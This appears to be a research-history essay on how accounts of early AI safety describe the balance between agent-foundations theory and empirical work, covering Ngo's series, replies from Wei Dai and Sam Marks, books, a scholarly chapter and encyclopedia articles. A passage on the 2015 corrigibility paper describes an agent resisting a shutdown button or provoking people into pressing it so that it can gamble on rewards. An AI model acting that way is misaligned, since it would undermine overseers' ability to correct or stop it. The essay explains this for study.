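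Ngo attributes this to deference to prestige. Holden Karnofsky had heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, and later recalled that the institute's lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise had seemed to him the most important fact about it. Daniel Dewey gave a similar reason in 2017 for keeping MIRI's grant modest. He argued that agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers and so would not draw new people into the field. Ngo objects that these researchers were poor judges of work on the risk because they did not yet take it seriously.

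The 10 per cent figure counts the OpenAI grant as safety funding. Without that grant, MIRI's share is about 27 per cent. The dates also fit poorly with Ngo's account, because MIRI's share of the field's spending had already halved between 2014 and 2016, before anyone had spent much of Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation may have kept MIRI small, but MIRI was already in the minority when the large grants began.

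Ngo's account therefore does not support the claim that agent foundations had a dominant share of AI safety research after 2016. He regrets that agent foundations, which he considers the best work in the field, had become marginal.

### The "partial paradigm shift"

According to *What just happened?*, alignment research started to become more pragmatic and empirical around the time OpenAI opened and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. Ngo counts "Concrete Problems" as an early step and its lead author, Dario Amodei, as one of the main people behind the new approach. But he tells the story mainly through Christiano, who wrote a lot down, while Amodei published little about his views at the time. Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long document on the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, the idea that AI would advance mainly by using far more computing power, but he never released it.

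Ngo warns that other people shaped events in ways that are harder to trace. Visibility bias also affects accounts of experimental work, where people don't usually look for it. Someone reconstructing the experimental work of 2016 to 2020 from public sources will find much more of Christiano than of Amodei, whatever their real importance.

Ngo calls the shift partial because "prosaic AGI" was both a forecast and a plan. He thinks the forecast has come true, since people are now much closer to AGI and have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. He thinks the plan went wrong at the start. Christiano's 2016 post contrasted aligning such an AGI with first understanding intelligence more deeply. Ngo suspects that Christiano and MIRI both saw deeper understanding as useful mainly for building a different kind of AGI from scratch. As he reads the post, neither considered a third option,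 in which companies build AGI with known methods and researchers use a deeper theory to align it.

Ngo now works on the third course, so he has a motive to find the gap. But the logic is sound, and it weakens a common use of the dominance claim. Studying idealised reasoners in 2015 did not commit anyone to expecting AI that reasons by proof. Ngo blames some of the confusion on the name "prosaic AI alignment". Christiano apparently meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but many people took it to mean a prosaic way of doing alignment.

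Ngo argues that the engineering at OpenAI soon diverged from the theory. Christiano, Irving and Leike had each proposed a way to supervise systems too capable for a person to check. They then trained systems on human judgements, first in toy environments and later with language models. Christiano's theoretical case rested on the safety of systems that imitate people, but the language-model papers added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capability would have done little differently in those papers.

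Amodei meanwhile pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because he thought alignment research needed a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this inside the company and Irving supported it. The account is second-hand, since Ngo was at DeepMind at the time, but it shows that "the safety people at OpenAI" disagreed about strategy.

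One justification for faster AI progress drew on an idea from the early forums, the "overhang". An overhang exists when developers could suddenly make a system much stronger by giving it resources that are already available, such as idle computers. Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed the possibility in 2008 as a background worry. Later, safety researchers at the companies argued that faster progress now would use up the overhang and make later progress more gradual. Ngo complains that everyone applied this argument to the input they personally wanted to speed up, and assumed that a shortage of something else would hold AI back.

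A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument. According to the commenter, its proponents accepted that powerful AI would arrive earlier, but expected it to improve more slowly once it was dangerous, because fewer computers would exist at that point. That would leave more months to study it. This is a better argument than the one Ngo attacks, though its value depends on how much useful work people could have done in the years lost to AI's earlier arrival. Both sides were using a concept from the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate to argue about whether to build large language models, which is relevant to the question of influence.

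Replying to comments, Ngo also offered what he called a very stylised retelling, which has three kinds of work in it:

- Direct work on the hard parts of alignment. He puts MIRI here, together with Christiano's theoretical proposals from before OpenAI.
- Work meant to lead to more of that direct work. This is Christiano's research at OpenAI.
- Work meant to help Christiano's kind of research along. This is Amodei's scaling of language models.

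He distinguishes work close to the problem from work far from it, which groups Christiano's early proposals with MIRI's theorems. Histories that divide the period between MIRI and Christiano no longer show this similarity.

### DeepMind from 2018 to 2020

Ngo's recollection of DeepMind is the part of the series with the best evidence. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had recently set up two teams that took AGI seriously. One was the technical safety team, which mainly hired people without conventional machine-learning backgrounds. The other, a secretive group that some of Ngo's friends called the "danger team", trained AIs to control characters in simulated worlds. For a while it was building a huge game world called Gaia, where agents were meant to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other, somewhat as animals had.

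Most of the researchers Ngo met at DeepMind in 2018 regarded the company's stated aim of building AGI as an eccentricity. In 2019 Leike gave the safety team a talk arguing that AGI might be about six years away if existing methods kept scaling up. Ngo remembers almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg being sympathetic. He notes that Leike and Amodei were too optimistic about the date, though closer than most of their colleagues. The only language research he recalls from 2018 and 2019 trained characters in game-like environments to follow written instructions, and he worked on some of it with Leike and Miljan Martic. In his account, DeepMind began seriously pursuing large language models only after Irving arrived from OpenAI, and Irving and Jack Rae started work on the first one, Gopher, in 2020.

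These memories matter for the charge that theorists prepared for the wrong kind of AI. Experimenters at one of the two leading companies were also preparing for an agent that learns by acting in a simulated world, not for a language model, so they tested safety in grids and video games. Before 2020, few people in either camp planned for language models, even among those who planned for neural networks.

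### What the series asks of today's researchers

Ngo argues that others should be wary of giving alignment researchers power, because they set out to advance safety faster than capability and, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, helped to do the reverse. He is not confident, though, that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He proposes dropping "alignment research" as a rallying cry and asking of any project whether it aims at deep understanding and whether the people doing it have integrity.

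Ngo models his warnings about the present on his account of the past. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to his series, quotes several of them. He warns that researchers now trust Anthropic too much, as they once trusted OpenAI, and that they are giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform, as they once gave up clear thinking about AGI to fit in with academic machine learning. He assigned that last episode to a third post, "Conforming to the ML Community", on the attempts to recruit mainstream researchers and their drawbacks. He had written about a related subject in February 2026, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*.

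These parallels are much weaker if the early field was less clear-headed than Ngo thinks. Wei Dai criticized him on this point.

### Wei Dai on MIRI's plans

Dai had been a prominent LessWrong writer since its early years and had often criticised MIRI's strategy. He objected that Ngo devotes pages to Karnofsky's eight years of error but leaves out an error by MIRI that lasted about as long. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team that might include a single philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been paying for that plan.

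Ngo asked how Dai knew that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated it around 2013 and that he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also said that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him after 2016 that the institute was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. He added the qualification that by 2016 MIRI was moving away from an AI that would carry out humanity's wishes in general, towards a limited one that could perform a single decisive task.

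Ngo defended the plan by arguing that nobody would get hurt if the theory failed, because MIRI meant to solve agent foundations before building anything. If the theory succeeded, he argued, MIRI would understand agents far better and could revise its strategy. He also complained that Dai was probably overstating how much of MIRI's strategy consisted of building the AI itself.

Ngo seems to have partly conceded the point since. In the second post of *What just happened?*, he writes that, as he understands it, MIRI used its pessimism about prosaic AGI to justify trying to build AGI on agent foundations, and he refers readers to Dai's comment for the details. Christiano's 2016 post then appears as an attempt to find a middle course between two groups that both had reasons to build AGI themselves.

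Dai's evidence is good for 2013 but thin for 2016, when it consists only of one colleague's remark and the lack of a retraction. Still, his account fits with MIRI having begun as a project to build AI and having turned to engineering-heavy research in 2017. If he is right, the theorems of 2013 and 2014 were meant as the design stage of a machine, and the people who proved them seem a good deal more ambitious and less like detached philosophers.

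Another participant in the discussion had been a research associate at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, and said that the paper on programs that cooperate by proof credits them with its main result. They had joined hoping to work on the mathematics of decision theory, but there was less of it than they wanted and there were several emails a day about saving the world. They left the programme within the year. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with MIRI's statement that agent foundations became its focus only in 2013. The participant calls the subject "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but doubts that it has much connection to the AI that companies are now developing.

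### Sam Marks's defence of the experiments

Sam Marks leads the Anthropic team that works on supervising very capable systems. He says he is probably a central example of the people Ngo would like to persuade to do something else. Much of his reply is about how science works, but three of its points concern the history.

One disagreement is about the order of experiments. Ngo had criticised Christiano for working on human feedback when his real interest was in more ambitious schemes such as debate between AI systems. Marks thinks any careful researcher would have started with human feedback. If a system trained by debate does well, the cause may be the debate or just the human judgements that come with it. Researchers can't tell which until they have measured how well a system does with human judgements alone. On this account, the experiments with human comparisons were the baseline needed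 to test the theory.

Marks also argues that questions about alignment can't be kept separate from questions about capability, because pursuing either kind soon raises the other. He doubts that Ngo, or anyone else, can recognise real progress by argument alone, and he sees practical applications as a way to find out which insights are illusions. Ngo replies that he doesn't want to forbid any questions. He objects to asking only whether a method works, because the answer gives very little information, while someone who studied debate out of curiosity, as Darwin studied beetles, could learn a great deal from it.

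Marks then set out the argument that would change his mind about his career: he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike had, their policy had made things worse, and so he should change his. He readily accepted the first premise, saying that he had nodded along to Ngo's list of Christiano's decisions and thought he would have made the same ones. The conclusion therefore depended on the second premise. Marks said that Ngo had listed the harms but assumed that the benefits were close to nothing. In Marks's view, today's systems could be a lot worse. They mostly don't do the damage they could, they write out much of their reasoning in language people can read, and they are somewhat useful on tasks whose results can't be scored automatically. Marks thought it likely that building AI out of language models had contributed to all three.

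Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected but put most of it down to luck. He declined to judge the overall effect because, he argued, nobody can reliably say what would have happened otherwise. He relied more on signs that people were fooling themselves. He noted, for example, that the original version of Christiano's later defence of the work on human feedback did not mention ChatGPT.

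Marks has the stronger argument about the history. Claiming that a group achieved the opposite of its aim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the group. If that comparison is impossible, Ngo cannot know that the group achieved the opposite, and the argument about trust loses its main premise. Another commenter made the same point, arguing that AI safety researchers might have done much better by working only on safety and still have left alignment further ahead, at each level of capability, than if they had never existed. This objection does not undermine Ngo's evidence of self-deception, which shows that the reasons people gave were often poor, whether their work did good or harm.

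### Agreement about a theoretical beginning

The critics seldom questioned Ngo's picture of the early years. They disagreed with him about whether starting with theory had been wise, but they all accepted that the field had started there. One thought Amodei's and Christiano's predictions had held up better than anyone else's, and in the same comment welcomed the series as the story from an "original MIRI-style AI safety" perspective. Another argued that theory often can't be developed until the machines exist, since steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Someone else corrected this, pointing out that James Watt's engine depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat.

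The account that agent foundations dominated early AI safety is true of the people who worried about catastrophe and published mathematics in 2013. It leaves out the machine-learning researchers who were training systems on human feedback from 2009, and whose methods Christiano and his colleagues adopted. It also counts several years of essays, conferences and community-building as research.

*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* is an outsider's essay that a LessWrong user recommended while strongly disagreeing with much of it. It traces the movement's ideas to "debates among academics and internet denizens". This account of the origins is vaguer but in some ways more accurate, because most of the early material consists of debates, and academics took part in them from the start.

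The discussion also shows how broadly people use the term "agent foundations". The commenter who sided with Amodei and Christiano said that some recent research seemed real, including multi-agent game theory and the use of causal diagrams to define an agent. Ngo replied that he considered at least these two to be agent foundations, and so counted them in its favour. Yet causal diagrams of agents were a speciality of DeepMind's safety researchers and fall outside the four core topics of MIRI's agenda. Someone else suggested that research on deception and inner alignment comes mostly from theoretical work, and wondered whether "theoretical AI safety" would be a better name for the whole tradition.

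As Ngo uses the term, agent foundations has more successes and a larger share of the early field, and it also includes a good deal of work on neural networks.

Ngo's figures for the field's composition are grants, and he doesn't count papers or researchers for any year. One commenter cited a study, "Safetywashing", which found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested rose closely with models' general capabilities. This supports Ngo's view that research labelled as safety is often hard to distinguish from making models better, but it doesn't show what people were working on in 2016.

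### Corrections from people who were there

Some replies corrected facts, and a few of the corrections changed the story. In Ngo's stylised retelling, Christiano left direct work on alignment for research at OpenAI because of arguments that Ngo called "pretty dodgy". A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had liked the work on human feedback. A second commenter specified that he had liked a follow-up to the original experiments, a paper on training language models to write summaries. Yudkowsky was pleased that the researchers expected the method to break if they pushed it too hard, and that they measured how far they could push it before it did. He called this "unprecedented back then". Ngo said this information moved him some way from thinking the research had predictably gone wrong towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet at the time.

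Ngo withdrew another claim entirely. He had originally contrasted Amodei with people who kept dangerous results to themselves, citing OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how steadily language models improve with size. Readers told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei was the senior author. Christiano also told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, although a recent book names him among those who favoured it. In both cases, someone had misjudged what a person wanted by relying on author lists or job titles, which are easy to find years later.

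The most useful addition came from a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018. This person remembers a working rule that the company should attract either favourable attention or none. Staff advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to say that such alarmism came from science fiction, that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and that a team of experts was making sure of it, then change the subject to health or climate. The resistance came from the middle layers of the organisation, not the top, and it took months of internal argument before the safety team could publish more about its work without getting into trouble.

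DeepMind was making its safety research less conspicuous in the same year that MIRI announced it would keep most results private, though for quite different reasons. MIRI published its policy, so historians can quote it, whereas DeepMind conveyed its rule through stern emails and training sessions, and it became known because someone who had been there commented on Ngo's post. Such an informal rule would have lowered the chance that an outsider noticed a given piece of DeepMind's work, which raises the visibility ratio in MIRI's favour for those years.

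Counts of papers also miss or misdate results that researchers chose not to publicise. Ngo mentions a researcher known as Janus, who knew more than a year before it became common knowledge that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step. As he understands it, she did not publicise the technique widely for fear of speeding up AI. One commenter recalled pressing members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, to keep quiet about the same discovery.

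Prominence has also shifted. A reader complained that the community now gives its attention to people who have worked at the big companies, and that nobody was inviting Scott Garrabrant onto podcasts. The reader searched YouTube for both men and found a great many talks and interviews by Ngo but only a couple of presentations by Garrabrant. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that in his own circle a job at an AI company counts heavily against a person, and that he would much rather invite Garrabrant to an event.

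## How books, scholars and reference works tell it

Ngo and his critics argued about a field most of them knew firsthand. Other people learn its history from books about AI companies, from scholars or from an online encyclopedia. Those accounts differ a good deal on who mattered, and very few indicate how much of the research was theoretical.

### Histories of OpenAI and DeepMind

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI by a journalist who began reporting on AI in 2018. RealClearBooks' *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025) lists the book's main dramas: the departure of the executives and researchers who founded Anthropic, the scramble to scale up ChatGPT, and the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. The last two happened after 2020. The first involved people who had worked on safety before then, especially Amodei, but their departure is more dramatic than the experiments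 they had been running.

In Hao's *Empire of AI*, safety appears mainly as a promise. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, Hao at first thought OpenAI's people were "the good guys" because they had founded it as a nonprofit "with safety enshrined" to check more commercial rivals. A writer showing how such a promise failed has to follow the leaders and their decisions, but has much less need to explain technical details such as how a reward predictor learns from pairs of clips.

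I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* concentrates on the sense of mission behind the pursuit of AGI, and has a section on "Boomers, doomers, and Altman". Boomers expect AI to bring abundance and want it soon, while doomers fear a catastrophe. Because these labels sort people by what they expect from AI, they place Yudkowsky, who wrote about decision theory, Christiano, who trained simulated robots, and Amodei, who scaled up language models, all close to the doomers. A reader who learns about the period through these labels has little reason to ask which kind of research the doomers did.

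Hao included people whom company histories usually leave out. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* reports that she interviewed entry-level workers around the world as well as OpenAI's leaders and scientists. Training on human judgements has depended on such workers since the experiments of 2017.

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and calls the book in part "a portrait of a remarkable human". A long summary on a personal blog, tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), begins with Hassabis reading *Ender's Game* during his doctorate. The novel is about a boy genius who has to save the human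 race, and Hassabis felt that someone had finally written a book about him.

The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing* praises Mallaby for returning to safety throughout his book, with growing urgency towards the end. The review's examples are all failed attempts at governance, including an independent panel for DeepMind's health work, OpenAI's nonprofit board and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Going by the reviews, both Hao and Mallaby treat safety as a question of who controls a company. Technical research such as MIRI's theorems and DeepMind's gridworlds doesn't fit easily into that question.

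Yudkowsky has a small but possibly important part in Mallaby's story. Mallaby reports that he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who had already given money to MIRI and its Singularity Summit. A *Book review* on LessWrong adds that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because DeepMind was a contrarian bet, but that by late 2012 he would not put in more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understood the concern about expense but found it bizarre to consider DeepMind too mainstream in 2012.

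MIRI's influence here came from Yudkowsky's personal contacts. In 2010 it helped to launch a company for building AI, and it did not make agent foundations its focus until three years later. Someone could still cite this introduction as evidence that MIRI dominated the early field through its influence, because DeepMind went on to build one of the main safety teams and might have started later or not at all without Thiel's money.

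Ngo used both books for his own series, so his agreement with them is not always independent. He and the LessWrong reviewer both say that DeepMind was slow to see the importance of scaling around 2019, though Ngo also had his own memories on that point.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's own book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is an argument about the future, written after MIRI had moved from its theorem-proving phase to policy and public communication in 2023. A sympathetic *Book Review* calls the book the "final form" of Yudkowsky's explanations for new audiences and stresses that it is about superintelligence, not the effects of the AI systems people use now.

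The book nevertheless affects how people picture the field. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work with AI, wanted to answer critics who said their work would destroy the world. They found no standard argument and no single text that united the AI safety community. However, they wrote, "it does have a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky". They replied to the new book because it came closest to a canonical case for doom. They complained that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on "vague theoretical arguments", illustrated with long parables.

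Barnett and colleagues needed a text they could rebut, and a popular book by a famous founder is much easier to rebut than several hundred papers by people who disagree with one another. The book was a reasonable choice for that purpose, but it is a poor source on what the field does. Readers may well conclude that AI safety is mostly theory and parable, but the essay gives no grounds for that conclusion, because it discusses the case for worrying about AI and leaves out the research done by people who share that worry.

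The press covered the book as a warning. A public radio headline described "doomers" predicting a "superintelligence apocalypse", and SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, referred to "Bay Area researchers" in its headline. Neither headline mentions any particular research, so a reader could assume that all AI safety researchers work the way these two researchers do.

### A scholarly history in three eras

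The most careful of these accounts is the chapter by Burden and colleagues. They limit it to existential safety, so it covers the narrow field in which the dominance claim has its best chance. They divide the history into three eras:

- **Before 2000: speculation.** The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge later argued that this might end the human race.
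- **From 2000 to 2014: formal arguments.** Yudkowsky and Bostrom are the two main figures. The era ends with *Superintelligence*.
- **Since then: growth.** Deep learning showed more clearly what advanced AI might look like, money and talent arrived, and experiments became more common.

Burden and colleagues describe hardly any agent foundations in "the largely theoretical work pre-2014", which they contrast with the third era, though the phrase sounds like a claim that agent foundations dominated until 2014. Their pages on Yudkowsky cover Friendly AI and what humanity would want if it knew more. Their pages on Bostrom cover the paperclip factory, Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, and the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Löb's theorem and logical uncertainty do not come up.

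Only one technical result from MIRI appears in the second era, the 2015 paper on corrigibility, and it stands in the part about Bostrom. Burden and colleagues use it to show that no value for being shut down works well. If the value is too low, the agent resists the button. If it is too high, the agent provokes people into pressing it. Setting the two outcomes equal creates a third problem, because the agent now has a reason to gamble. Suppose that carrying on safely is worth 50 points and so is being shut down. A bet with even chances of 100 points or nothing is also worth 50 on average. But an agent that can force a shutdown whenever it loses will receive 50 points instead of nothing, so the bet is now worth

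$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 50 = 75.$$

The agent should therefore take large risks and have itself shut down after all but the best outcomes. This is a good example of early theoretical work, but its topic is outside the core of MIRI's agenda.

Agent foundations appears in the third era under the name "embedded agency". It is one of four research directions that Burden and colleagues chose to represent recent work. The others are Christiano's scheme for breaking tasks into checkable pieces, debate between AI systems, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. They introduce embedded agency as the exception in a field that had largely turned to experiments. They see time as its main difficulty, because mathematical frameworks take years to develop and will probably arrive too late if today's methods lead fairly directly to superintelligence.

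The amount of text gives a rough idea of emphasis. By a rough count, the part on Yudkowsky and his institute runs to 450 words, and the part on Bostrom to about 1,200. In the third era, embedded agency gets about 180 words. The other three directions and a passage on safety benchmarks get about 1,200 between them. A reader who took space as a measure of research would put agent foundations at

$$\frac{180}{180 + 1200} = 13\%$$

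of the technical work after 2014. Burden and colleagues did not mean their word counts as estimates, so the closeness to the lower figures from publications may be luck. At least their readers will not come away thinking that agent foundations was most of the field in 2018.

Readers may still come away with too theoretical a picture of those years. Well over half of the material on the third era concerns arguments, scenarios and forecasts. For instance, the chapter reports Garfinkel's objection to the claim that AI systems will tend to seek power because most possible goals call for it. Most ways of arranging the windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, but engineers choose the arrangement that keeps them all shut. The features of most possible designs tell us little about the designs that people will pick. Burden and colleagues thought that several such criticisms had force but that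 the case for worrying survived them.

The chapter gives experimental work less room than its share of papers would suggest, and omits some of it. The benchmarks it covers include DeepMind's gridworlds; OpenAI's Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to avoid hazards; and SafeLife, which tests for side effects. But training on human judgements, the method with the largest practical effect, appears only as one possible component of Christiano's scheme, and the main text does not mention "Concrete Problems". According to the chapter, two of the four chosen directions, debate and breaking tasks into pieces, had been less well verified than most machine-learning techniques and rested more on reasons to expect them to keep working for stronger systems.

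Burden and colleagues describe this history as progress from speculation to "a rigorous, academic discipline", and welcome criticism of older arguments as part of that progress. Ngo describes many of the same changes as a retreat. Both accounts begin with theory and move towards experiments, so a reader could conclude from either that agent foundations dominated the early field, whether as praise or criticism of that period.

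Other scholars treat the split between AI ethics and AI safety as the main division. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) begins with a talk given in November 2022 by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just taken a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Months earlier, he had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". In accounts of that quarrel, MIRI's logicians and OpenAI's engineers are on the same side, so the difference between them does not matter much, although the claim that agent foundations dominated early AI safety depends on it.

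### Encyclopedia articles

As of late 2026, the history in Wikipedia's article on AI safety mentions neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky. It starts with a 1949 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, then moves to Blay Whitby's 1988 book on ethical AI and a panel set up in 2008 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. The panel was sceptical of the more radical fears but called for more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". In 2011 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "AI safety engineering". The article then covers Bostrom's book and the open letter of 2015.

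The editors chose "Concrete Problems" for the second period and call it one of the first and most influential technical agendas. They also list White House workshops in 2016, a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California that produced a set of principles, and the DeepMind safety team's 2018 outline of the field's problems, grouped under specification, robustness and assurance. Someone who read only this article would think of early AI safety as the work of universities, companies and official committees.

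This is probably because the encyclopedia's editors are supposed to rely on published sources that are independent of their subject, which excludes most forum posts and much of what MIRI put on its own website. A scientific society's panel leaves the kind of record they need. The visibility ratio for readers of this article is therefore well below 1. The panel also helps correct histories that start with Yudkowsky, though it was one study group and not a research programme.

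The article on AI alignment is organized by problem rather than by date. It takes its statement of the problem from Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. The editors quote Russell on side effects and the difficulty of specifying goals, name Christiano in discussing how to supervise capable systems, and credit Hubinger and colleagues in discussing deceptive systems. Soares and Yudkowsky say that their paper on corrigibility introduced the term "AI alignment problem", though the problem itself is much older.

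The article on MIRI gives a different history. It covers the founding, the Singularity Summit, the years when the offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley, and the large donations. The editors describe the institute's early research as work on the control problem and on designing friendly AI. The phrase "agent foundations" appears only in the title of one listed publication, and the text doesn't explain the programme. Readers can therefore learn that MIRI was early and well known but not what its mathematicians did, which makes it easy to use "agent foundations" loosely.

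One machine-written wiki on AI safety says that MIRI "dominated" the field's founding period, which it ends in 2015. A language model writes such a page by recombining what people have already written, so the page shows only how the story gets retold. The claim is defensible with that end date, at least for the last two years of the period, but the date is the part readers are most likely to forget.

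### Emphasis on founders

None of the accounts in the table gives a figure for the share of any line of research. The entries for the three books are based on their descriptions and reviews.

| Account | Dates covered | Main characters | Machine-learning work that stands out | Claim about shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao | OpenAI's founding to the mid-2020s | Altman, OpenAI's leaders, its workers | ChatGPT | None reported |
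| Mallaby | Hassabis's early life to the mid-2020s | Hassabis | AlphaGo, protein folding | None reported |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Mainly the future | Superintelligent machines | Little | None reported |
| Burden and colleagues | 1950 to about 2022 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom, then many researchers | Interpretability, safety benchmarks | "Largely theoretical" before 2014 |
| Encyclopedia, AI safety | 1949 to 2026 | Academics, companies, governments | "Concrete Problems" | None |
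| Encyclopedia, AI alignment | 1960 to 2026, by problem | Russell, Christiano, Hubinger | Learning from human preferences | None |
| Encyclopedia, MIRI | 2000 to 2025 | Yudkowsky, Soares | None | None |

Books emphasise founders partly because a story holds together more easily when the same person is there at the start and the end. Hassabis has led DeepMind since 2010, and Yudkowsky has been at MIRI since 2000. Christiano moved between organisations, so he would appear in only part of any one organisation's history. Access also matters. A writer who spends thirty hours with one man will know what he felt about a novel he read as a student, and nobody has published that kind of detail about the people who built the gridworlds.

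Some events are also easier to narrate than others. A founding, a resignation or a dismissal happens on a particular date, in a particular place, among people who want different things. The effect of "Concrete Problems" consisted of thousands of citations over several years, so a writer has no single day to build a chapter around.

This preference for founders does not always make MIRI more prominent. In the two company histories, the main characters are Altman and Hassabis, and Yudkowsky is a minor one at most. He becomes the main character when the writer starts from the fear of superintelligence, as Barnett and colleagues did. Depending on where the writer starts, focusing on founders can hide agent foundations or make it look like the whole field.

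Dividing a history into periods can exaggerate the share of theory even if the writer has no favourites. Suppose a field had five researchers in its first period, all of them theorists, and fifty in its second, of whom ten were theorists. Theorists were then 15 of 55 researchers, or 27 per cent. A scrupulous historian gives each period one chapter and, within each chapter, divides the space according to the number of people. Theory fills all of the first chapter and a fifth of the second, so its share of the book is

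$$\frac{100\% + 20\%}{2} = 60\%.$$

Each chapter is accurate, but most of the book is about theorists. The numbers are invented, but the real field also grew very quickly after 2014, and historians seldom lengthen a chapter in proportion to the number of people working in the period it covers. Readers can avoid the mistake by considering each period separately, though this is harder to do from memory than with the book open.

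Some writers avoid the problem by organising their material differently. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020, before ChatGPT. Christian interviewed many researchers, most of them in machine learning, and arranged the book by subject in three parts, "Prophecy", "Agency" and "Normativity". Its history of AI starts with neural networks such as the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the 1950s, so the technology that companies later used appears in the book before any theory of ideal agents.
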